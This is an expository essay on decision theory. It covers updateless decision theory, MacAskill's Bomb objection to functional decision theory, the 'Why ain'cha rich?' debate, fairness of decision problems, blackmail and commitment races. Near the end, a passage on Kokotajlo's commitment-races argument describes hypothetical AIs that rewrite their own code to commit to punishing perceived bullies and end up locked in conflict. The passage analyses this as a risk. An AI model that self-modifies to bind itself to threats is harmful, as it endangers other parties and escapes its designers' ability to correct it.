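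UDT's recommendation to pay Omega depends on the prior. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of them, and the chance that it is No-mega is p. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega after meeting Omega, because that would mean updating on an observation. It has to rely on how likely it considered each of them beforehand. Sticking to a prior can also hurt an agent that has learned something important about its rivals.

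Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless choice. In the first, the agent itself gains. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem that faces a weaker predictor it can simulate gets the million if it settles on one-boxing and ignores what it could compute about the forecast. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, only an alternative self that the agent now knows doesn't exist would have gained. An agent that cares only about its actual results has a reason to be updateless in the first kind of case but needs a further argument in the second.

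Transparent Newcomb is harder to classify. Someone who sees the million and still takes only that box gives up $1,000. But with a nearly perfect predictor, she probably sees the million only because she is disposed to take one box, so she benefits from her policy.

### A coin that could only have landed one way

One reply to the objection about the known outcome is that heads was a real possibility, or even that the coin landed heads in another branch of reality. Nesov rules out the second idea by stipulating that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly every branch. The probability of one half then describes what you knew rather than what could have happened. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where this number comes from.

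A later version replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi that you have never calculated. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid if told it was odd. Before you know the digit, you consider odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 on average. But if the digit is odd, it could never have been even, so the situation in which your policy earns money is mathematically impossible.

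If being updateless means judging policies by what you believed before you learned the answer, an agent following UDT should pay here too. But it must then ignore some of its arithmetic as well as its observations, and it isn't clear how much. You might once have been 50% confident that the digit was odd, but a computer that had the digit stored from the start would never have assigned that probability. According to LessWrong, a full statement of UDT requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which would specify how confident to be in mathematical claims you haven't yet worked out. Researchers haven't settled on such a theory.

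### Bomb

The best-known objection to FDT, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a case in which following its advice is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and otherwise left both boxes empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

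CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for the right box, while FDT recommends the left one. If your procedure is to take the left box even when it contains a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so there will be no bomb and you will save $100. This policy carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, so it is the better one unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. If you value your life at $10 million, FDT recommends the right box once the predictor's error rate is above 1 in 100,000.

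MacAskill bases his argument on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs:

1. If you are certain what each act would lead to, you should choose the act with the best result.
2. You are certain that taking the left box means burning to death and that taking the right box costs $100.
3. Losing $100 is better than burning to death.
4. So you should take the right box, and FDT is wrong.

Some people object that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that you can be certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that a similar principle would apply to near-certainty. His principle also rules out one-boxing when you can see the million, and paying the driver once you are safe. Bomb has the same structure, but following the policy means you lose your life instead of $1,000. Someone who accepts FDT in the milder cases can't reject it in Bomb merely because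 it recommends the worse of two known outcomes.

Defenders of FDT often answer that using Bomb as a counterexample means judging a policy by the one case in a trillion trillion in which it fails. Similarly, we don't think people should buy lottery tickets just because someone wins. This comparison is imperfect, because someone who declines a ticket doesn't know whether it will win, while the person in Bomb can see the bomb. A closer comparison would be refusing to buy a ticket you already knew would win.

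In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way to put agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process. He rejects starting from the moment when the bomb is in view. The description of Bomb includes a predictor who might have left both boxes empty, so he counts that possibility too, and agents who would take the left box hardly ever see a bomb.

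MacAskill finds this standard unconvincing. He imagines that you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both, you learn that you prefer hummus. He argues that if you judge by your prior, you should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the best policy according to your prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich example, since UDT lets you act on what you learn, but it doesn't answer Bomb, where the best policy requires you to do something that you now know will kill you.

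*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by emphasizing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. That supports the claim that people who would take the left box almost never face a bomb. But MacAskill can accept this claim, because he is asking what someone who does face a bomb should do.

He also offers a way to accept part of what FDT's supporters want. In his "global" version of CDT, we evaluate acts, character traits and rules separately, each by its own effects. It could then be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though each act of defecting is also right. Parfit similarly separated rational dispositions from rational acts. FDT's supporters would object that this leaves the agent with no reason to act as someone with the best character would.

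FDT's advice also depends on what the simulation saw, which the case doesn't specify. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that if the simulation saw two empty boxes, it would have taken the left one for free, and the predictor would then not have placed a bomb there. If you do see a bomb, she must have made a mistake, and she never simulated your response to it. UDT therefore recommends paying $100 for the right box, and the objection no longer applies.

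If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. The commenter notes that a purely selfish person would still take the right box, because the choice makes no difference to you if you are a simulation about to end, and it saves your life if you are real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". According to the commenter, this may be a defect in a theory for people, but it seems less of a problem for artificial agents, which designers don't have to make selfish.

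For someone who does care about the original, the right choice under CDT in this version depends on which box she expects to take. Suppose she follows the thirder's rule for beliefs about which copy she is. If she expects to take the left box, a real person like her would almost never see a bomb, but the simulation always would. So if she sees one, she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, and taking the left box saves the original $100. If she expects to take the right box, the simulation and the original both see a bomb, so she has a 50% chance of being real, and under CDT she should pay the $100.

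## Whether ending up richer shows a theory to be right

Defenders of FDT answer the Bomb case by considering how everyone who follows a theory fares, including the many who never see a bomb. The best-known argument for one-boxing, "Why ain'cha rich?", is also based on how well a theory's followers do. Its name comes from one-boxers taunting two-boxers with the question, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

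### The taunt and Lewis's reply

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version by Ahmed and Huw Price. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up with more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. If a theory's followers foreseeably end up with less than people who choose differently, the theory is mistaken.
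4. CDT recommends taking both boxes.
5. So CDT is mistaken.

If the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so nobody disputes the first two premises. Wells (2019) objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the third may assume what the argument is meant to prove. If that premise means that people should choose the act with the highest expected return given that they choose it, it restates EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that one-boxers are richer because they choose rationally.

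Another explanation, from David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), is that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is there before anyone chooses.

Lewis concluded that one-boxers don't have to agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He had hoped they could agree on at least that much. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT.

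- If EDT favors two boxes, the million goes to one-boxers, so EDT favors one box.
- If EDT favors one box, the million goes to two-boxers, so EDT favors two boxes.
- If the two choices are tied, nobody gets the million, so EDT favors two boxes by $1,000.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no predictor can carry out this policy. A follower of EDT who knows the rules can never expect the irrational choice to be the one that pays. She can therefore go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality while Lewis goes on denying it, a situation he called a standoff.

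### Unequal opportunities

Wells develops Lewis's reply with a case in which an observer checks people's eye color instead of predicting their choices. The observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is richer but leaves $1,000 behind each time, while Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor scans brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers are rich because people with that feature usually get a full box.

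One-boxers can reply that Blue and Green know the color of their own eyes, so their choices give them no evidence about the boxes, and EDT tells both to take two. In Newcomb's problem, people don't know what the scan showed, and their choice is evidence about it. Wells's case shows that people can be rich without choosing well, but one-boxers may still be rich because they chose well.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that some two-boxers did have an opportunity to get the million. He starts from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced to the debate about free will. A surgeon, Black, has put a chip in Jones's brain that can detect a pattern that always appears just before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama instead. Jones votes for Obama without interference, but he seems to have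 had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

Ahmed then has Black control a payment machine instead of Jones. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always comes before pressing M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones knows how it works, presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues:

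1. Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody was interfering with his choice.
2. He had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, for the same reason that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
3. So he had an opportunity to get the million.

A two-boxer could reject the first step because Jones's brain never showed the pattern that comes before pressing M, but then it is hard to see how anyone could have done something they didn't do. An easier reply is that Black's standby plan takes away no opportunities in either case. Ahmed allows for this reply, since he claims only that people who accept the usual verdict about Jones's vote can't also say that two-boxers never had a chance.

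If one-boxers and two-boxers do have different opportunities, a fair comparison should equalize them. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents such a comparison in a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica points out that she averages $900,000 and Chloe only $101,000. Chloe asks what each of them would earn from the same series of boxes. If the million-dollar box is full 90% of the time, as Erica can expect, taking both boxes earns an average of $901,000, compared with Erica's $900,000. If it is full 10% of the time, as Chloe can expect, taking only that box earns an average of $100,000, compared with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe's choice earns $1,000 more in both series.

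Erica replies with a game in which a predictor who is 80% accurate hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects a player not to choose. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking the white door in the same games. The same is true, with the doors swapped, of someone who always picks white, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's standard. She eventually concludes that rational choosers are the ones who create the most wealth in the long run, not the ones who have the most.

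### When followers of EDT end up poorer

Causal decision theorists can also use the taunt against EDT. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* discusses a bet devised by Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Followers of EDT therefore lose an average of 70 cents per bet, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

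Ahmed answers that "foreseeable" should mean foreseeable from the evidence the agent has when choosing. Someone who knows her bet will win can't foresee a loss. Schwarz replies that judging theories by their expected payoffs given the agent's evidence and choice is just applying EDT, so the argument for EDT has EDT as a premise.

Wells describes a case in which a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. The coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets you nothing extra. A predictor has forecast your choice and set a light accordingly.

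| | Check in the box | Bill in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted you would take it for free | Light on | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Predicted you would pay | On or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

You can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. This example assumes a perfect predictor. If the light is on, paying for the box means that it contains the check, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free means a two-thirds chance of the check, for an expected gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying means an expected loss of about $3,667, and taking the box for free means a loss of $4,000. So a follower of EDT who looks will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she instead pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and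 gains $1,000 on average.

The follower of EDT would avoid the loss if she could bind herself, but Wells, like Meacham, doesn't think this excuses the theory. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that once the problem is properly specified, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. Weatherson takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two groups start with different evidence about what they will do later, and answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one. If this difference makes the comparison unfair, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails for the same reason.

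Weatherson adds a game that avoids the complaint. You see how a fair coin lands and say "up" or "down". A demon has already predicted your strategy but can't see the coin, and it then guesses how the coin landed. If the coin landed heads, "up" pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 400 if it guesses tails, while "down" pays nothing either way. If the coin landed tails, "up" pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 28 if it guesses tails, while "down" pays nothing if it guesses heads and 44 if it guesses tails.

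Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT says "down", because she expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess tails. She averages 42. A follower of a version of CDT that Gallow defends says "up" after tails too. The demon then learns nothing from what she says and guesses at random, so she averages 127.

If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, followers of EDT would do better. That prize is available only after heads, when everyone chooses the same way. So which theory makes people richer depends on a number that is irrelevant to the only choice the theories disagree about. Weatherson concludes that these comparisons measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, so defenders of EDT can't consistently rely on them. His argument doesn't apply to theories like FDT, which already judge a choice by what would have been best at the start.

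### Fair and unfair problems

Supporters of FDT therefore need a different answer to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad theories. For example, a predictor might pay only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. They propose comparing theories only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand, not on how it decides.

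It is easy to build an unfair problem for any theory T. An examiner reads each person's decision procedure and gives $1,000,000 to everyone except followers of T, who get nothing whatever they do. They might get the money by switching theories before the examiner arrives, but then they would no longer be followers of T. T could be any theory, including FDT, so no theory does best in every problem.

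Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor pays everyone it expects to one-box, whether they do so because they follow EDT, because they follow FDT or, for example, because they dislike transparent boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that whether the problem is fair depends on what it means for an outcome to depend on what the agent does.

| Kind of dependence | Is Newcomb's problem fair? |
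|---|---|
| Causal | No, because the agent can't affect what is in the opaque box |
| Evidential | Yes, because the choice is evidence about what is in the box |
| Through the agent's decision procedure | Yes, if the predictor modeled the procedure; no, if it relied on genes |

The test can rule out the examiner who punishes followers of T, but it can't settle whether two-boxers have a fair complaint, because each theory's own notion of dependence gives the answer its supporters need.

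The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's Revenge, in which the million goes to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such cases as unfair, because the predictor punishes people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since each predictor favors people with a certain disposition. A supporter of FDT can reply that one-boxing earns you the million in Newcomb's problem, while nothing you do in Newcomb's Revenge will earn it. But a causal decision theorist will say that nothing you do now will earn it in Newcomb's problem either.

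The definition of fairness also has a technical gap. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of one particular follower of FDT. The payoffs depend only on acts, but that follower always matches her copy and loses, which seems unfair. They suggest comparing her result with that of a follower of CDT who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to construct such corresponding problems in general. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in fair problems and that a precise definition of fairness has yet to be found.

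### Judging an act by the people disposed to do it

Schwarz also questions whether the success of people with a certain disposition shows which act is right. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He blackmails only people he expects to pay, and he is rarely wrong. According to FDT, you should refuse. Schwarz considers this insane, because once you are being blackmailed, you can no longer avoid it.

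Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer mistakenly targets one refuser in 10 million. Payers lose $1, and refusers lose an average of 10 cents. But among people who receive the threat, payers lose $1 and refusers lose $1,000,000. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* dismisses the second comparison on the grounds that followers of FDT never receive the threat. *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1* similarly suggests asking which theory you would want to run, knowing that you might meet a blackmailer.

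In reply to a reader who made a similar point, Schwarz explained that he meant a blackmailer who can make mistakes, so refusers do sometimes face the choice. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how people do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits he can't prove his test is better.

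He also describes a case where he thinks followers of FDT do worse even on average. You are deciding whether to have a child, which would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist and be miserable than never exist. FDT recommends having the child, because if it recommended staying childless, you probably wouldn't have been born. If a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, a follower of FDT gets 10, while a follower of CDT whose father also followed FDT stays childless and gets 100.

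Heighn, in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3*, calls this unfair because it punishes people for following FDT, not for what they choose. The *Reaction* changes the case so that the father follows whatever theory his child follows. An FDT follower still gets 10, but a CDT follower gets 0 because her father wouldn't have had her. This removes the bias against FDT but brings back the original dispute, because anyone making the decision already exists and is better off childless.

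Schwarz suggests that we can get most of FDT's practical benefits by changing what agents want. For example, a clone in a prisoner's dilemma who cares as much about the other clone's sentence as her own can have good reason to stay silent, even under CDT. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. The *Reaction* objects that this replaces the problem instead of solving it. The objection holds for the puzzle as stated, but Schwarz is discussing how to design an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, and a designer can choose the agent's desires as well as its decision theory.

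### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. In June 2026 he proposed a framework that defines it. He describes a situation with structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes and a random term for everything else. He represents an agent by a full set of random terms, and he models the agent acting differently with an operation like Pearl's "do" operator.

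The equations also include each agent's decision theory and beliefs. A theory's performance is the average utility that would result if a policymaker made the whole population follow it, perhaps by teaching it in schools.

Sjölander defines EDT and CDT in terms of averages over the population. He proposes an alternative, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each agent chooses the act that would be best for that particular agent. Suppose that 60% of people would be happy if they smoked and unhappy if they didn't, and that the reverse is true of the rest. Under CDT everyone smokes and 60% are happy, while under PDT only that 60% smoke and everyone is happy.

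He proves that no theory performs better than PDT if two assumptions hold:

- Followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities that the theory tells them to compare.
- A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

The first assumption requires followers of EDT and CDT to know only averages, but it requires followers of PDT to know exactly how each act would turn out for them. Unsurprisingly, nobody can beat people who know this and choose accordingly. Sjölander suspects that some authors already take CDT to be about the individual agent. On that reading, PDT is CDT for agents who know all the consequences of their acts.

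The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the theory people follow may influence the forecast. CDT and PDT both recommend two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. EDT's advantage in average payoff is then

1,000,000Δ − 1,000

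so EDT performs better when Δ is above 0.001. For this calculation, Sjölander assumes that the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under any two theories that lead everyone to the same act.

If the predictor scans people's brains and is 90% accurate under either theory, Δ is 0.8 and EDT wins by $799,000. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, the policymaker's intervention doesn't change the forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000, even if the predictor was 90% accurate before the intervention. For instance, if half the boxes are full, a population of two-boxers averages $501,000 and a population of one-boxers $500,000.

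A theory that recommends randomizing can sometimes do better than both. At the best mixture, a slight increase in the probability of two-boxing raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by a thousandth as much. Neal's predictor with three simulations works this way, which is why taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games earned an extra eight cents.

Sjölander's measure is explicit, but its result depends on when the policymaker intervenes. The $799,000 is also what a commitment to one-boxing is worth under CDT before the predictor examines the agent. If the policymaker intervened after the examination, Δ would be zero and CDT would win. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that schools should teach one-boxing and still think that one-boxing is a mistake for someone already in front of the boxes. The measure also allows unfair problems, in which the payoffs depend directly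 on which theory people follow, so any theory can be made to come last.

### Which people to compare

Schwarz points out that comparing people's winnings is informative only if they faced the same choice. If a host offers followers of CDT a fine menu and followers of EDT a choice between rotten meat and stale bread, we can't judge who chose well by the quality of their dinners. But the theories disagree about when two people face the same choice.

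| Theory | Two people face the same choice if | Who does better, opaque box | Who does better, both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | They have the same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| CDT | Everything outside their control is the same | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| FDT | The setup is the same, whatever they see in the boxes | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz prefers CDT's standard but concedes that he can't defend it without assuming what is in dispute. He thinks the same is true of the other two standards, so "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. A comment on the *Reaction* quotes Caspar Oesterheld's similar view that choosing a measure of performance is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory.

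A supporter of FDT replied that an experiment could show EDT to be wrong. The experiment would put 1,000 people, half of them with termites, through XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter. But a follower of FDT would count everyone's losses, while a follower of EDT would count only the losses of people who received a letter. They could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about which theory did better.

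## Threats and commitments between agents who predict each other

Most of the predictors discussed so far follow a fixed rule and gain nothing from it. A blackmailer, by contrast, wants something from the agent and may choose whom to threaten by predicting who will pay. The agent can also predict the blackmailer, so each has a reason to influence what the other expects.

### A blackmailer who threatens only people who will pay

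Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the threatener must make the threat plausible. A blackmailer who can predict people can avoid this problem by threatening only those who will comply, because she then never has to carry out a threat.

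Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail case from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both of you, and publishing it would cost each of you $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless you pay her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She predicts perfectly whether you would pay, and runs the program only if you would.

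| | Your policy is to pay | Your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens only people she expects to pay | You lose $1,000 and she gains $1,000 | She makes no threat and nobody loses anything |
| She threatens everyone | You lose $1,000 and she gains $1,000 | You each lose $1,000,000 |

In the first row, a policy of refusing saves you $1,000. CDT and EDT still recommend paying once the program is running, because you are then choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, as it did with Schwarz's $1 blackmailer. A follower of CDT or EDT would pay a small sum beforehand to commit herself to refusing.

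The blackmailer may also wrongly expect a refuser to pay. If she does so with probability e, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000e on average, so refusing is better than paying if e is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that you should refuse even when you hold the letter and know that she has made a mistake. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying.

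Now suppose she has committed to threatening everyone, whatever she predicts. Refusing no longer prevents the threat, so all three theories recommend paying. If you don't know which kind of blackmailer you will meet, and the selective kind never makes mistakes, refusing is the better policy only when the chance of meeting the committed kind is below 0.1%.

Committing to threaten everyone is risky for her, though. If a share s of her targets pay, she makes an average of 1,000s − 1,000,000(1 − s) dollars per target, which is positive only if s is above about 99.9%. So if people refuse selective blackmailers but pay committed ones, they give blackmailers a reason to commit.

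### Whose policy is fixed

*The Blackmail Equation* (2010), a blog post based on a model by Yudkowsky, works through a case in which both sides reason about each other. A baron and a countess have had an affair. If he reveals it, each loses 100 units of utility. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 units and he gains 10. The baron can choose among four tactics, and the countess treats his tactic as fixed and chooses her best response to it.

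| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tell | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always tell | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Tell only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Tell only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron therefore chooses blackmail, the last tactic, and never has to carry out his threat. But suppose he treats the countess's policy of never paying as fixed. Telling then costs him 100 and gains him nothing, so he keeps quiet and she loses nothing. Each of them does best if the other responds to their policy, but they can't both get this.

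A commenter on the post concludes, "Who precommits first wins." Another objects that a program has no first moment at which to precommit, because its source code already determines what it will do in every situation. A third suggests a more careful policy for the countess. She would refuse blackmailers who would have left her alone if she had been certain to refuse, and pay those who would have threatened her regardless. But she would also refuse any who had deliberately made themselves into people who would threaten her regardless.

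This removes the incentive to commit, as long as the countess can tell how the baron came to be the way he is. If she can't, she risks either paying someone who committed in order to exploit her or being ruined by someone who would never have backed down. Refusing every threat can also be fatal, as it would be for Parfit's islander, who would die rather than give up a coconut.

### Chicken and commitment races

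The countess and the baron have different roles, but two agents with the same role can face the same problem. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| You go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

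If neither driver can commit, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to go straight with probability 10%. Each then expects −0.1, and neither could do better by being the only one to change strategy. But if you visibly throw your steering wheel out of the window, the other driver can only choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, so they will swerve and you will get 1. The other driver could do the same to you, so each of you wants to commit first.

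Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this is a general problem for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless doing so would hurt its reputation too much. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

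The danger is that both may commit before either knows what the other has done. Suppose you can't see whether the other driver still has a steering wheel, and you think there is a probability q that it is already gone. If it isn't, the other driver will see you throw yours out and will swerve. The expected value of committing is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

Let q be the probability that the other driver has already committed to going straight. If you wait, you will find out in time to swerve. You get −1 if they have committed, and −0.1 if they haven't and you both fall back on the equilibrium, so waiting is worth −0.1 − 0.9q. Committing gets you 1 if they haven't committed and −10 if they have, so it is worth 1 − 11q, which is better than waiting if q is below about 11%. If both drivers put q at 5%, committing looks worth 0.45 to each and waiting about −0.15, so they both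 throw out their steering wheels and each gets −10.

In a game of Chicken, if the other driver can predict that you will look at what they have done before you decide, they can safely go straight, because you will swerve to avoid a crash. They will swerve if they predict that you will go straight without looking. You lose by looking because the other driver can predict how you would use the information, so you may prefer not to have it.

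An agent can also learn about its opponent by thinking, since even a rough guess about how someone else will reason is a kind of low-quality simulation of them. Kokotajlo therefore warns that which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has worked out about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. An agent that understands this has a reason to commit before it has thought much, which is when it is most likely to choose a bad commitment.

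In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

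Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A is committed to the second standard and B to the first, their demands add up to about 117 units, which is more than there is to divide, even though both standards are respectable and neither side set out to exploit the other.

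Kokotajlo argues that capable agents could foresee this and still commit early, because each benefits from doing so even though they would all benefit from learning more first. To the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that people are bad at committing themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. A program could bind itself to a threat by changing its own code.

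### Deciding what to ignore

Updateless agents seem to have no need to rush into commitments. Such an agent always follows the policy that looked best before its observations, so it will later behave as it would have committed to behave. It can also learn whatever it likes, because learning that the other driver in a game of Chicken has thrown out their steering wheel won't make it swerve unless its policy was to swerve in that case.

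Being updateless helps an agent facing someone who responds to its policy, but two updateless agents can still crash in a game of Chicken. Suppose each ignores the other's policy when choosing its own, so that the other can't exploit it. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that they are then back to playing Chicken simultaneously. Each will go straight if its prior makes it sufficiently likely that the other will swerve, and their priors need not agree or be accurate.

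Learning helps an agent make better decisions in most situations, and an agent that fixed its policy after thinking for three seconds could be badly wrong about the world and its opponents. But each thing it learns and responds to may give someone else a way to influence it. The agent faces this trade-off for every piece of information, including facts of mathematics and game theory.

If an agent learns everything before deciding what information to use, that decision can depend on everything it has learned, including what it has learned about its opponent, who may be able to predict this. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is still relying on its earlier beliefs, which may be poor. Many intermediate theories have the agent respond to some kinds of information and ignore others. Decision theorists don't know of a general rule for choosing among these theories,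 and an agent has to choose using whatever it already believes.

An ideal updateless agent that has worked out its whole policy from its prior never needs to avoid learning anything, because the policy already specifies the best response to each piece of information. But a real agent has to decide how long to think before it settles on a policy, and its opponent may be responding to that decision too.

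Updatelessness helps with one kind of mistake. Suppose an agent commits to a demand only because it has never heard of another reasonable standard of fairness. DiGiovanni points out that if the agent asks what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, it can revise the commitment when it learns of the other standard. But if it insists on its demand because it expects the other side to give way, better reasoning about fairness won't necessarily change its mind.

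### Conditional commitments and fair demands

The obvious remedy is to make one commitment depend on another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to make the commitments credible. In Chicken, each driver could commit to swerving if the other does, and both would get 0. But a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway can get 1 by driving straight, and so has no reason to make that commitment. DiGiovanni distinguishes problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone agrees on which outcome to aim for, from bargaining problems, where they don't. Better ways to verify commitments solve the first kind but not necessarily the second.

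For bargaining problems, people often suggest committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose you and someone else must split $10, and you consider $5 each fair. If they demand $8, you could accept with a probability of 60%. They would then expect 0.6 × $8 = $4.80, which is less than the $5 they would get by asking for a fair split. This removes their reason to be greedy, and you can still accept some unequal deals.

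This works if they choose their demand in response to your policy. If they settled on $8 without considering your policy, you average only $1.20, and 40% of the time neither of you gets anything. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to be confident that they will respond to you, since you deliberately avoided responding to them. The proposal would also work if nearly everyone reasoned their way to the same policy. But two agents can both follow FDT and still differ in how they model a problem, what evidence they notice and which approximations they use, so their choices may be only loosely linked.

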